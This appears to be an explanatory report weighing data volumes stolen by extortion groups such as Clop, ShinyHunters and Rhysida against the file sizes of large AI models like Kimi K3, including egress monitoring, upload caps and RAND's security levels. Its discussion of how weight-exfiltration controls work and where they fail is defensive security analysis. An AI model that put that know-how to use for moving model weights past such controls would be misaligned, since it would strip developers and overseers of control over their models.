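# Data Theft by Extortion Groups and the Size of Frontier AI Weight Files

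## What is being compared, and the two arguments built on it

In data-theft extortion, a group copies files from an organisation's computers and demands money not to publish them. The groups often say how much they took, and the claimed total for a single victim can reach several terabytes. The largest publicly downloadable AI models, such as the Chinese model Kimi K3, also take up a terabyte or more. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the files of their most capable models private, so a criminal would have to copy them from a guarded network.

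Comparing these two quantities can lead to opposite conclusions. If criminals already steal terabytes of data, an AI model's size seems to offer it no protection. But a file that large is also hard to move quickly or without being noticed, which seems to favour defenders.

### How data-theft extortion works

An attack usually begins with access to one account or one machine. *Ransomware, extortion and the cyber crime ecosystem* (2023), by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and National Crime Agency (NCA), describes a chain of tasks that different criminals can perform and sell to one another. Some specialise in gaining access, typically by tricking employees out of their passwords or exploiting software that the victim has not updated, and then sell that access. One buyer is Medusa, a ransomware operation with more than 500 victims by April 2026. Medusa offers these brokers between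 $100 and $1 million for access to a network, according to CISA, FBI and HHS's *#StopRansomware* (2025), an advisory that the three US agencies updated in August 2026.

Once inside, the intruders move to other machines, look for data worth stealing and copy it to computers they control. This copying is called exfiltration, and it is the step where the amount of data matters. The ransom demand comes last. NCSC and NCA note that in many cases victims do not know anything has happened until the end.

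Storing stolen data and running a "leak site", where a group names its victims and publishes their files, takes a good deal of money and effort. Europol's *IOCTA 2026* (2026) gives this as the reason many criminals work through ransomware services, which supply the software, the storage and sometimes the negotiators in return for a share of each ransom. At Qilin, a leading service in 2025, the attackers keep 80 to 85 percent of the ransom. A small group can therefore rent the means to handle large volumes of data.

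Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that the victim cannot use them. In double extortion, the criminals also steal the data, then demand payment both to unlock the systems and to keep the data private. Other groups skip the encryption and rely on theft alone. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, attributes the shift toward theft alone to better backups, better automated defences against encryption, faster data theft and the legal penalties that victims face after a leak. Genevieve Stark of Google's threat intelligence group told CyberScoop that theft alone may not have overtaken traditional ransomware, though momentum is in that direction.

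It is less clear that theft alone is profitable. Europol finds many victims more willing to pay to prevent a leak than to recover their files, but the incident-response firm Coveware reports nearly the reverse. In *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026), Coveware estimates that close to 25 percent of victims paid after a mass theft by the group Clop in 2021, while none of the victims it recorded paid after a similar Clop campaign in 2024. Coveware sees only its own cases. It expects some groups to return to encryption, which has always given them more leverage.

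File size matters only for the theft half of double extortion, because encryption requires no large transfer. Mascellino (2026), in *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models*, reported on attackers who deployed ransomware built to destroy AI model files in place. A developer could lose the use of a model this way without any of its data leaving the developer's systems.

### Model weights and why a full copy matters

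Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Training adjusts them until the model produces useful output, and a computer then uses them to answer each request. Anyone with a full copy and enough hardware can run the model.

According to the research organisation RAND (2024), model weights are attractive to thieves because training a model costs far more than running it. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Generating about 750 words with a finished model cost less than half a cent. A thief avoids the training cost but must still pay to run the model and work out its architecture (the arrangement of its parts), which RAND considers harder to keep secret than the weights.

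A copy also frees its holder from the developer's control. Sella Nevo, whose team wrote the RAND study, made this point in an interview that Rodriguez and Harris (2024) published as *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*. The developer can't monitor what people ask the copy to do, and the holder can retrain it to drop its refusals. The developer also can't recall a copy once somebody has put it online.

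An extortion group that steals a tenth of a company's emails still has something to publish, but a tenth of a model's weights is close to useless because the model needs numbers from across the whole set to produce a sensible answer. This difference matters for any question about size, because stopping a transfer halfway can protect a company that is losing weights even though it may do little for one that is losing documents.

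### Units, egress and the two kinds of control

A bit is a 0 or 1, and eight bits make a byte. A gigabyte is a billion bytes, a terabyte (TB) is a thousand gigabytes, and a petabyte is a thousand terabytes. Some software counts in powers of two instead, which makes its "terabyte" about 10 percent larger. Engineers usually give file sizes in bytes but network speeds in bits per second, and confusing the two makes a result wrong by a factor of eight. A connection of 1 gigabit per second carries at most 0.125 gigabytes each second.

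The weight file is the stored copy of the weights, usually split into many files. Its size is roughly

*total parameters × bytes per parameter*

where the total parameters are all the numbers in the model, including those it does not use for a given word. The precision is the number of bits that store each one. A model with one trillion parameters takes up 2 TB at 16 bits, 1 TB at 8 bits and half a terabyte at 4 bits.

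Egress is data leaving a network or a protected part of it. Egress monitoring means watching outbound traffic for unusual amounts, destinations or content. It can stop a theft only if a person or an automated system recognises the alert as a sign of theft and cuts the connection while the transfer is still running.

A bandwidth limit is a cap on how fast data can leave, and it holds whether or not anyone notices a theft. What it guarantees is a minimum duration:

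*shortest possible transfer time = size of the file ÷ cap*

An intruder who stays unnoticed can wait that long. A cap on speed therefore delays the theft, and the delay is useful only if monitoring detects the intruder in the meantime. A cap on the total amount of data that may leave is stricter, because a file larger than the cap cannot get out by that route no matter how long the thief waits. Ryan Greenblatt's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024) explores such a cap for inference servers, the computers that hold the weights and answer users' requests. Companies may combine limits with monitoring. Anthropic, for example, announced controls in 2025 that restrict outbound traffic and help its staff detect unusual flows.

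### The argument that size does not protect weights

Set out in full, the first argument has three premises:

1. Criminal groups have removed terabytes of data from many individual victims.
2. The weight files of frontier models, the most capable models of their time, are of the same order of size.
3. The networks of AI developers resemble the networks of those victims.

If all three hold, size does not protect frontier weights from criminals.

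There are many figures for how much data extortion groups steal. Hinton (2026), in *Ransomware Victim Counts Held Flat. The Stolen Data Didn't*, reports a count by the security company Zscaler in which several groups averaged more than a terabyte per victim. But the count draws on leak sites, where criminals have reason to exaggerate. A claimed volume is the amount a group says it took. Confirmed volumes, which are established by the victim, a regulator, a court or someone who examined the leaked data, are a better test of the premise.

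Anyone can look up the size of a frontier model's weight files if its developer has published the model, but outsiders have to estimate the size for private models, which are the ones worth stealing.

The conclusion depends on the networks being similar, which is the premise people are most likely to leave unstated, and there is good reason to doubt it. NCSC and NCA found that criminals gain most of their access opportunistically, and that most ransomware incidents follow from poor basic security, such as missing updates or weak passwords. Medusa also picks victims because their software is out of date. The victims on leak sites are therefore a sample of organisations that were easy to enter, and what criminals took from them is weak evidence of what they could take from a company that spends heavily on guarding one particular file.

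There are also reasons not to dismiss the premise. The NCSC and NCA add that many victims took security seriously but had networks too complex to protect evenly, which could also describe a fast-growing AI company. Nevo called the software AI developers depend on "shockingly insecure" compared with other software.

Coveware reports that in Clop's campaigns, including the 2023 thefts through the file-transfer product MOVEit, the whole attack often took place outside the victim's own network. Such a theft is almost no evidence of whether the victim would have noticed a terabyte leaving its own servers. It is a closer precedent for a developer that has placed copies of its weights with other companies. The evidence relevant to the premise is therefore how often victims noticed large transfers as they happened and where AI developers keep their copies.

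### The argument that size helps the defender

The second argument starts from the same file sizes:

1. Model weights are very large compared with most of the secrets that thieves steal.
2. Large transfers are slow, conspicuous or both.
3. Defenders can notice such a transfer and stop it before it ends.

If these hold, size gives the defender an advantage. RAND adopts a version of this view as a starting assumption. It takes frontier models to require terabytes of storage and to be growing, which makes theft "easier to monitor or prevent". Greenblatt explains the reasoning more fully. Someone protecting source code or a dissident's emails has to stop a small amount of data from slipping out among a lot of legitimate traffic, whereas weights are so large that fairly simple restrictions on uploads may be enough to stop their theft.

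The size of model weights can change, however. In a later note on the same post, Greenblatt found the idea somewhat less compelling because developers, particularly OpenAI, had begun to favour smaller models. File sizes across successive models, and the effect of storing them at lower precision, show how much this weakens the idea.

How long a transfer takes depends on the connection, so the relevant figures are transfer times at realistic speeds. A transfer is more conspicuous when little else is leaving the network. A terabyte might stand out in a small office but go unnoticed in a data centre that normally sends out far more than that every day. The chance of stopping a transfer can be judged by comparing how quickly organisations have detected and interrupted real thefts with how long those thefts took.

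This argument, too, has an unstated premise, which is that the weights leave through a connection the defender controls. Those controls do not apply if someone steals a second copy from a less protected system, or if an employee carries the weights out on a storage device.

The two arguments could both be right, because they concern different kinds of network. One draws on what has happened in ordinary corporate networks, most of which were not designed around a single very large secret. The other concerns what a developer could achieve by designing a network that way. If both are right, the protection comes from the design, and the file size only makes that design possible.

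### Three senses of "barrier"

People who call file size a barrier to theft may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

A barrier in the strongest sense makes theft impossible. File size could be such a barrier only if there were also a firm limit on the total data that can leave, and only against thieves who have no other way to get the weights out.

A barrier can also make it likely that the defender catches the thief. The timing of detection matters more with extortion than with espionage. A spy wants the theft to stay secret for years, so discovery at any point does some damage. An extortion group announces the theft itself, because otherwise nobody would pay, so discovery after the transfer has finished harms it very little. Detection is therefore a barrier to such a group only if it happens while the data is still moving.

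In the weakest sense, a barrier makes theft take more time, storage or skill. This can still matter to criminals who choose their victims by return on effort. The NCSC and NCA note that criminals earn far less for their work by targeting a particular organisation than by taking opportunities as they arise. The weights of a frontier model may be valuable enough to make a targeted attack worthwhile.

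How much a barrier is worth also depends on who is trying to get past it. RAND sorts attackers by capability and defines five security levels, each of which should be enough to thwart one class of attacker and all the weaker ones:

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic or moderate efforts |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
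| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states |

Extortion groups belong at SL3. RAND's measures for that level include automated anomaly detection and tight restrictions on who can access the weights and how. Hardware-enforced limits on output rate appear only at SL4, among the defences against states. Some of the experts RAND consulted considered such limits extremely useful and compatible with normal business, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use.

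## How much data extortion groups have stolen

Two accounts of the same theft can give very different sizes without either being wrong. One may report the group's claim and the other an investigator's measurement, and the two figures may cover different files.

### Which figures can be compared

Extortion groups often don't make clear whether the figure they quote is the size of the data before or after compression. Documents, source code and database tables contain a lot of repetition, so software can often compress them to a fraction of their original size. The numbers in a weight file look close to random and shrink much less. If thieves compress 2 TB of documents to 500 GB before sending them, only 500 GB leaves the network, and that is the figure to compare with a weight file.

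The volume a group publishes can also differ from the volume it stole. The group may hold files back to sell or to make another demand later, so the published volume is usually a minimum. But a published set can contain duplicates or material from older leaks, and then its size overstates the theft.

The right figure to compare with the size of a weight file is the amount stolen from a single victim, because a weight file sits inside one organisation and the thief needs all of it. A group that takes 10 GB from each of 200 companies ends up with 2 TB, enough to match a large weight file, but it has never moved more than 10 GB past any one company's defences. The largest loss from a single victim shows how much criminals have managed to steal at least once, but the typical loss is a better guide to what they manage routinely.

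### MOVEit: thousands of victims, no total in bytes

In late May 2023 the group Clop, also written Cl0p, began exploiting a flaw in MOVEit Transfer, a program that organisations use to send one another large or sensitive files. The program's maker, Progress Software, did not yet know about the flaw. Clop used it to copy files from servers running the program, without encrypting anything, and demanded money to keep the files private.

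Using breach notices, company filings and Clop's leak site, the security company Emsisoft counted more than 2,700 organisations and 95 million people as victims of the MOVEit theft. That makes it one of the largest data thefts on record by number of victims. Nobody has produced a reliable total in bytes.

One reason is that breach laws generally don't require an organisation to report the size of the files it lost, only to tell people that it has lost their personal data and what kind of data it was. Each victim also knew only about its own files, so only Clop could add them up.

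Even the count of victims is hard to interpret, because many victims did not run MOVEit themselves. The National Student Clearinghouse, which handles enrolment records for American colleges, lost files concerning nearly 900 schools. A tally by organisation counts each of those schools, although the files came from the Clearinghouse's system.

Clop did claim specific volumes for some victims, including 169 GB from Maximus, a US government contractor. Maximus estimated that the files held data on 8 to 11 million people, and it was among the campaign's worst-hit victims by number of people affected. The claimed volume is still only about a sixth of a terabyte, which is unsurprising because a file-transfer server mostly holds files in transit, not an organisation's whole archive. Extrapolating from a few such figures to all 2,700 victims would not give a meaningful total, because the victims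 differed so much in what they kept on these servers.

The MOVEit attack is good evidence that one group can steal data from thousands of organisations in a short time, but poor evidence that criminals can take a terabyte from a single organisation.

### Snowflake: what the court papers establish

Snowflake is a US company whose customers store and analyse data on its cloud servers. In 2024 criminals logged in to customers' accounts with stolen passwords. Krebs (2026), in *Canadian Man Pleads Guilty in Snowflake Extortions*, reports that they went after accounts that did not require a second proof of identity. Their targets included Ticketmaster, LendingTree, Advance Auto Parts and Neiman Marcus. The criminals took the data directly from Snowflake's servers, so it never crossed the customers' own networks.

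News reports usually put the number of victims at 165, but the meaning of that figure has changed. In June 2024, 165 organisations had been warned that they were potentially exposed (Infosecurity Magazine, *Threat Actor Breaches Snowflake Customers, Victims Extorted*). That October, a US grand jury charged Connor Moucka and John Binns with a conspiracy against at least 10 organisations (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, *Indictment*, 2024). By the time Moucka pleaded guilty in August 2026, prosecutors were saying that the conspirators had compromised the data of at least 165 customers (U.S. Department of Justice, *Canadian Man Pleads Guilty to Hacking U.S. Cloud Storage Provider*).

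Both the indictment and the plea announcement put the group's total downloads only at "terabytes", which is the closest the case comes to a confirmed total for the campaign. If the group took 10 TB, for example, the average loss would be about 60 GB per customer. Losses were surely uneven, and a few customers may have lost a terabyte or more each, but showing that would take evidence from other sources about individual victims.

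**Ticketmaster.** The group ShinyHunters advertised a 1.3 TB database covering about 560 million Ticketmaster users for $500,000. The Record's *Live Nation confirms Ticketmaster breach after hackers hawk stolen info* reports that Ticketmaster's owner, Live Nation, acknowledged that it had found unauthorised activity on 20 May 2024 in a cloud database holding mainly Ticketmaster data, and that criminals had begun offering the data for sale a week later. Live Nation did not say how much data was taken. Reporters at TechCrunch and several researchers checked some of the records and found that they belonged to real people.

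The claim is at least possible, since 1.3 TB spread over 560 million users comes to about 2,300 bytes each. That is roughly a page of text, a reasonable size for contact details and a few orders. The indictment also describes an unnamed entertainment company, very probably Ticketmaster, whose data went on sale on the same day, 27 May, with records on hundreds of millions of customers. The indictment supports the claimed number of customers better than the claimed number of terabytes.

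Counts for the theft from **Advance Auto Parts**, an American car parts retailer, differ widely. The seller advertised 3 TB of data for $1.5 million and listed 380 million customer profiles, 140 million orders and 44 million loyalty and gas card numbers, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hackers steal and offer for sale 3TB of data* (2024). The company told state regulators that 2,316,591 people were affected, according to The Record's *Advance Auto Parts says more than 2 million impacted by data breach*. Have I Been Pwned, a site where people can check whether their data has leaked, lists 79 million unique email addresses on its page *Advance Auto Parts Data Breach*.

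The company counted people who had lost details such as Social Security and driver's licence numbers, while the seller counted customer profiles, and one person can have several. The 160-fold difference between their figures therefore doesn't show that the seller exaggerated by that much. The seller claimed more profiles than there are people in the United States, so many of them must be duplicates, out of date or not people. The 79 million addresses show that the theft was far larger than the company's figure alone suggests. None of the three counts confirms the 3 TB figure.

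**AT&T.** The stolen records are well documented, but nobody has published their file size. AT&T (2024) told investors that intruders copied records of customers' calls and texts from a third-party cloud platform between 14 and 25 April 2024. Most of the records covered a six-month period in 2022. Moucka has since admitted to stealing such records for more than 100 million AT&T customers. The indictment describes the theft of about 50 billion call and text records from an unnamed telecommunications company over nearly the same dates.

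The size of the theft can be roughly estimated from the number of records. A call record needs at least two telephone numbers, and two ten-digit numbers take up 20 bytes as plain text. Fifty billion pairs would take up 1 TB before compression, and dates, durations or other details would add to that. Compression would reduce the total, perhaps several-fold, because the same numbers recur often. The theft was therefore probably between a few hundred gigabytes and a few terabytes. This estimate assumes a record format and is not a confirmed volume, but it does not depend on the thieves' claims.

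Prosecutors alleged that the group stole names, addresses, dates of birth and gift card numbers belonging to millions of an unnamed retailer's customers, and that in June 2024 it had more than 10 GB of this data sent to a computer in Washington State. The full theft may have been larger. A list of several million customers can fit in 10 GB (0.01 TB), so a theft affecting millions of people does not necessarily involve a large amount of data.

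It is plausible that extortion groups have stolen terabytes of data from single victims, but the Snowflake cases don't prove it. Two ransomware cases from 2026 provide better evidence.

### Berlin: 5.79 terabytes claimed, then published

In August 2026 attackers broke into the part of Berlin's state network that serves two ministries, one for urban development and housing and the other for transport and the environment. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *Berlin says it won’t pay ransom after hackers steal government data* that officials believe the thieves took the data between 7 and 12 August. Berlin disconnected the affected systems on 14 August.

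Rhysida, a ransomware service active since at least May 2023, then listed Berlin on its leak site. It claimed to have stolen 5.79 TB of data, including 46,500 contracts, and offered it at auction with a starting price of 30 bitcoin, about $2.3 million. At that point Berlin confirmed it had lost data and received a demand, but it did not confirm the amount or say that Rhysida was responsible. Governing Mayor Kai Wegner refused to pay.

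The deadline passed on 4 September, and the state government announced that experts had found the whole dataset on the dark web. *Rhysida Publishes Berlin Government Data After €2m Extortion Demand* (Coker, 2026) gives its reported size as 5.7 TB in about 1.4 million files. That averages about 4 MB per file, which is plausible for ministries that handle building plans, scanned contracts and reports. Berlin's data protection authority separately confirmed that the attackers had stolen a large amount of data from the two ministries and put it online. Its officials were still reviewing the files because there were so many.

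This is much stronger evidence than a number on a leak site, because anyone can download and measure the files once a group has published them, and investigators had an obvious reason to do so. The volume is still not strictly confirmed, because neither the state government nor the regulator gave its own figure. The reported 5.7 TB may be Rhysida's number.

It is also unclear whether the published set was complete. Antoniuk (2026) reported in *Berlin investigates new data leak after hackers publish stolen login credentials* that more material from the Berlin network, including login credentials, appeared online over the following weekend. Either the experts were wrong to call the first release complete, or the thieves held files that they had never advertised. Both explanations would mean that the thieves took more than they first published.

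Berlin is therefore the best public example of criminals stealing several terabytes from one victim. The data came from two ministries, but they share some computer systems and run their own section of the state network, so it makes sense to treat them as one victim.

### The Ukraine and FBI case: 1.4 terabytes from a victim that paid

Ukraine's Office of the Prosecutor General and the FBI announced in November 2026 that they had uncovered an international ransomware network, some of whose suspected members had belonged to the older group Conti. According to the Ukrainian news report *Викрали 1,4 терабайта даних і вимагали мільйони доларів* ("They stole 1.4 terabytes of data and demanded millions of dollars") (InternetUA, 2026), the network used double extortion against firms in industries including oil and gas, pharmaceuticals, logistics and finance. Police carried out 66 searches, and four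 suspected key members are in custody.

In one of the largest thefts investigators documented, the group stole 1.4 TB from an unnamed American company. It demanded $10 million to restore access to the company's data and settled for $5 million.

The 1.4 TB figure comes from a criminal investigation, so the group had no opportunity to inflate it for publicity. But no court has tested it, and investigators may have taken it from the group's own messages or records. It is more reliable than a leak-site claim but less reliable than a measurement by the victim.

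At least 28 companies paid this network a total of more than $40.5 million. The amount of data stolen is public for only one of the 28 thefts. It was more than a terabyte, and investigators described the theft as among the largest they had documented, so the other 27 companies may have lost less.

The payment is also weak evidence of what the data was worth. The group demanded more than four times what Rhysida demanded from Berlin, for about a quarter as much data. But the group had locked the company's systems as well as copying its files, and a company that cannot operate may pay just to get its systems back.

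### Smaller thefts that companies or regulators have acknowledged

In October 2025, a group called Crimson Collective claimed to have stolen about 570 GB of compressed data from the software company Red Hat. According to Unit 42's *Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters*, the claim covered more than 28,000 internal development repositories, which hold source code and its history, and an estimated 800 reports on work for customers. Red Hat confirmed that someone had broken into one of its instances of GitLab, a system for storing and sharing code, but the 570 GB figure is still only the group's own.

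Source code compresses well, so the files could easily exceed a terabyte once unpacked, but the thieves moved only 570 GB if they compressed the files first. Of all the thefts here, this one is the most similar to stealing model weights, because the thieves took a technology company's internal work from a system its developers used. But unlike part of a weight file, a single code repository is useful on its own.

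Confirmed volumes from earlier cases are similar. Victims or regulators reported thefts of between about half a terabyte and one terabyte each from the outsourcing company Capita, the British Library and the Australian insurer Medibank. Attackers using Rhysida's service also carried out the British Library theft, three years before the Berlin case.

Many other victims never say how much data was stolen. After Rhysida attacked Cookeville Regional Medical Center, a hospital in Tennessee, in 2025, the public figure was the number of patients affected, more than 337,000. As the Snowflake cases show, such a number could mean a few gigabytes of text or terabytes of medical scans.

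### Claims of a petabyte

Two claims in the first half of 2026 were far larger than anything above. ShinyHunters claimed to have stolen close to a petabyte of data from Telus Digital, a Canadian company that runs call centres and other services for businesses. An anonymous seller claimed to have more than ten petabytes from the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin, which runs large calculations for Chinese research institutes and companies.

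Both claims had some support. Telus Digital confirmed that intruders had got into some of its systems, and specialists who looked at samples from the Tianjin material considered them plausible. But a sample can only show that the thief reached some real files, not how many more the thief copied. The difference between the amount of data reached and the amount copied is especially large at organisations like these. A call-centre company may store years of recorded calls, and a supercomputing centre stores the output of enormous simulations. An intruder with access to a petabyte of storage could describe all of it as stolen after copying a small part.

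Publishing the stolen data provided the best evidence in Berlin, but it is of little help with claims as large as one petabyte, which is about 170 times the volume that Rhysida claimed. A group would struggle to host that much data for the public, and few researchers could download it to check. Without the victim's own records of what left its systems, such a claim is very hard to confirm or refute.

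The comparison with weight files does not depend on the petabyte claims, because the Berlin case supports it even if they are false. A thief who can remove 5 TB from one network has moved more data than a trillion-parameter model takes up at 16 bits. If the petabyte claims are true, much larger thefts are possible from organisations that routinely handle huge amounts of data.

### How far to trust the criminals' figures

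Extortion groups use leak sites to advertise their thefts, and they face no penalty for inventing the amount of data stolen. A larger figure makes the theft sound more damaging, puts more pressure on the victim and attracts buyers. Zscaler's averages all come from leak sites, so they may be inflated.

Groups can only exaggerate so much, though, because buyers can ask for samples, and when a group publishes everything, the public can compare the files with the claim. In the Berlin case, a very large claim seems to have held up. The number of people affected is easier to inflate than the number of bytes, because a seller can count every row of a database as a customer, as the 380 million profiles from Advance Auto Parts suggest. Claims deserve the most suspicion when the group has published only a sample, or nothing.

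Criminals' promises to delete stolen data are less reliable than their figures for how much they took. According to the indictment in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, the telecommunications company received links to copies of its stolen data on 17 May 2024, confirmed that they worked and paid for deletion the same day. From August, the conspirators demanded more money from it. Such a victim may know quite precisely what the thieves hold, but has good reason to keep that private.

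The largest gap in the evidence concerns victims that pay quietly. Groups generally keep a victim off the leak site if it pays, so the public record heavily overrepresents victims that refused. The public learned of AT&T's payment because a hacker spoke to journalists. The Record's *AT&T reportedly paid ransom for deletion of stolen call logs* reports a payment of $370,000 and notes that AT&T declined to comment. The theft of 1.4 TB from an American company became known only through a criminal investigation.

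This omission biases the figures by an unknown amount and in an unknown direction. If companies that lose more data are more willing to pay, leak sites miss many of the largest thefts and the typical volume is higher than it appears. But companies also pay because their systems are locked, which is unrelated to how much data the thieves copied.

News coverage adds a bias with a clearer direction, because journalists write about thefts that sound large. Any list of well-known cases, including the table below, will therefore contain more of these thefts than a random sample would. Such a list can show that criminals sometimes take terabytes from one victim, but not how often they do.

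This evidence supports a narrower version of the claim that criminals have removed terabytes from many individual victims. Berlin and the unnamed American company are good evidence that such thefts have happened, at roughly 5.7 and 1.4 TB respectively. The evidence that there have been many still comes mostly from the criminals' own figures.

| Victim | Date of theft or report | Claimed volume | Confirmed volume | Source of the figure |
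|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximus (MOVEit) | 2023 | 169 GB | None; the company estimated 8 to 11 million people | Clop |
| AT&T (Snowflake) | April 2024 | None public | None; about 50 billion records, if AT&T is the telecommunications company in the indictment | U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington |
| Unnamed retailer (Snowflake) | April to May 2024 | None public | None for the whole theft; prosecutors alleged a transfer of over 10 GB | U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington |
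| Ticketmaster (Snowflake) | May 2024 | 1.3 TB | None; the owner confirmed the intrusion | ShinyHunters, reported by The Record |
| Advance Auto Parts (Snowflake) | Reported June 2024 | 3 TB | None; 79 million email addresses in the data | The seller, reported by SiliconANGLE; addresses from Have I Been Pwned |
| Red Hat | October 2025 | About 570 GB, compressed | None; the company confirmed the intrusion | Crimson Collective, reported by Unit 42 |
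| Telus Digital | Reported 2026 | About 1 petabyte | None; the company confirmed an intrusion | ShinyHunters |
| National Supercomputing Center, Tianjin | Reported 2026 | Over 10 petabytes | None | Anonymous seller |
| Two Berlin ministries | August 2026 | 5.79 TB | No official figure; Berlin confirmed the theft and publication, reported as 5.7 TB | Rhysida, reported by Antoniuk and Coker |
| Unnamed US company | Announced November 2026 | None public | 1.4 TB according to investigators, untested in court | Ukrainian prosecutors and the FBI, reported by InternetUA |

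## How large frontier weight files are

With precision given in bits, the rough size of a weight file is:

*size in bytes = total parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8*

*Kimi K3*, the Chinese company Moonshot AI's description of the model it released in July 2026, lists 2.8 trillion total parameters. They would take up 5.6 TB at 16 bits each, 2.8 TB at 8 bits and 1.4 TB at 4 bits. Moonshot chose a 4-bit format, and Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives the file's actual size as 1.56 TB.

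### Why the published file is larger than the formula predicts

Part of the extra 0.16 TB comes from the number format. Four bits can represent only 16 values, which is too few to cover both very small and very large weights. MXFP4, the format Moonshot uses, therefore divides the weights into blocks of 32 and stores an extra 8-bit number for each block. The computer multiplies every weight in the block by that number. These extra numbers add a quarter of a bit per parameter and bring the expected size to 1.49 TB.

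The rest probably comes from parts of the model that Moonshot left at 16 bits, such as the layers that relate the words of a text to one another. Storing about 50 billion parameters, less than 2 percent of the total, at 16 bits would account for the remaining 0.07 TB. So the formula works, but at low precision its estimate is roughly 10 percent too small.

The 1.56 TB file is the complete model. Storing weights at lower precision, called quantization, usually reduces quality somewhat because it rounds every number. Moonshot limited the loss by applying the rounding during the later stages of training, so that the weights could adjust to it. Converting the published file to 16 bits would produce a 5.6 TB file containing no more information, so a thief would need only the smaller one.

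### Why total parameters set the size

Kimi K3 is a "mixture-of-experts" model that uses only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each word or piece of a word. In nearly all of its 93 layers, it selects 16 of 896 separate groups of weights, called experts. Developers build models this way because the computation needed to produce a word depends mostly on the parameters used for that word, called active parameters.

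At 4 bits each, 104 billion parameters would fit in 52 GB, less than many phones can store. But the model may use a different 16 experts in each layer for the next word, so anyone running it, including a thief, needs all the experts.

Moonshot's figures can also be used to check the estimate of 50 billion parameters at 16 bits. The model uses 16 of its 896 experts, or one in 56, for each word, which comes to about 49 billion expert parameters. The remaining 55 billion or so active parameters must belong to the parts that the model uses for every word. The two estimates are close, which is consistent with Moonshot storing the experts at 4 bits and most of the rest at 16.

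A model's active parameter count is a poor guide to its file size, as two models from the French company Mistral show. Mistral lists 41 billion active parameters for Large 3, and Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, gives 49 billion for Large 4. The total counts are 675 billion and 1 trillion, so at equal precision Large 4's file is about 48 percent larger, although the model uses only 20 percent more parameters per word.

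### The largest open models

Moonshot published the weights of a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 5 November 2026, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). The Chinese business news site 虎嗅网 reports in *Kimi最大迷思是，它什么都想要，但卡是有限的* (2026) that the model keeps K3's 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot spent more computing power on the later training that sharpens particular skills and did not repeat the initial training on huge amounts of text.

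The Chinese technology journalist 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, puts K3.1 Pro at about 5.6 TB at 16 bits and 1.4 TB at 4 bits. These figures match the formula exactly, so they were probably calculated rather than measured. If Moonshot stored the model in the same way as K3, the real file is close to 1.6 TB. However, the download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, carries the label "8-bit precision", which would mean 2.8 TB if it described every weight. The label may refer only to how the weights are packed, since software often stores two 4-bit numbers in one 8-bit byte.

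*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) lists DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese model, at 1.6 trillion parameters. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K2* paper (2025) lists the company's previous generation at 1 trillion parameters. Mistral released the weights of Large 4 in late October 2026.

| Model | Weights published | Total parameters | Size at 4 bits | Size at 16 bits | Size of the published files |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
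| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 1.4 TB | 5.6 TB | 1.56 TB, measured |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 1.4 TB | 5.6 TB | About 1.6 TB if stored like K3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 0.8 TB | 3.2 TB | 0.8 to 3.2 TB, depending on precision |
| Mistral Large 4 | October 2026 | 1 trillion | 0.5 TB | 2 TB | 0.5 to 2 TB, depending on precision |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1 trillion | 0.5 TB | 2 TB | 0.5 to 2 TB, depending on precision |
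| Mistral Large 3 | December 2025 | 675 billion | 0.34 TB | 1.35 TB | About 0.68 TB, calculated from 8 bits |

Moonshot's largest model nearly tripled in parameters within a year, and 虎嗅网 reports that the company plans to make its next flagship even larger. File sizes can grow more slowly than parameter counts if developers store each parameter in fewer bits. For example, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters at 4 bits has a file only 40 percent larger than one with 1 trillion at 8 bits.

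File size is also a poor guide to a model's worth. K3.1 Pro and K3 have the same number of parameters, but K3.1 Pro scores about 55 on a general index by the testing company Artificial Analysis, while K3 scores about 44. A thief would have to copy about as many bytes to steal K3, the older and noticeably weaker model.

### Training checkpoints are larger

These sizes are for the copy of the weights that a company uses to answer users. During training, developers also save checkpoints so they can resume after a failure. A checkpoint contains the weights and the extra numbers the training software needs to make its next adjustment.

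Training software commonly keeps a 32-bit copy of each weight and two 32-bit running averages of recent adjustments, for a total of 12 bytes per parameter, compared with half a byte in a 4-bit file. At that rate, a checkpoint for a model of K3's size would be about 34 TB, and thirty of them would fill a petabyte. Some training methods produce smaller checkpoints because they keep only one average or store it at lower precision.

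The size of a checkpoint gives a developer little protection. A thief who only wants to run the model can take the weights without the averages, and the weights make up a third of such a checkpoint even before any rounding. The inference servers also hold a smaller copy. A complete checkpoint is mainly useful to a thief who wants to continue training the model, and few extortion groups would have the hardware for that.

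### Estimating the size of closed models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish how many parameters their leading models have. Outsiders have tried to work it out from how fast and how cheaply a company serves a model, because larger models generally cost more to run.

Erdil (2024), then at the research group Epoch AI, used this approach in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*. He assumed that OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, had 1.8 trillion parameters, and estimated that its successor GPT-4o had about 200 billion and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion. At 16 bits per parameter, GPT-4's weights would take up 3.6 TB and GPT-4o's 0.4 TB. He warned that the GPT-4o estimate could easily be off by a factor of two.

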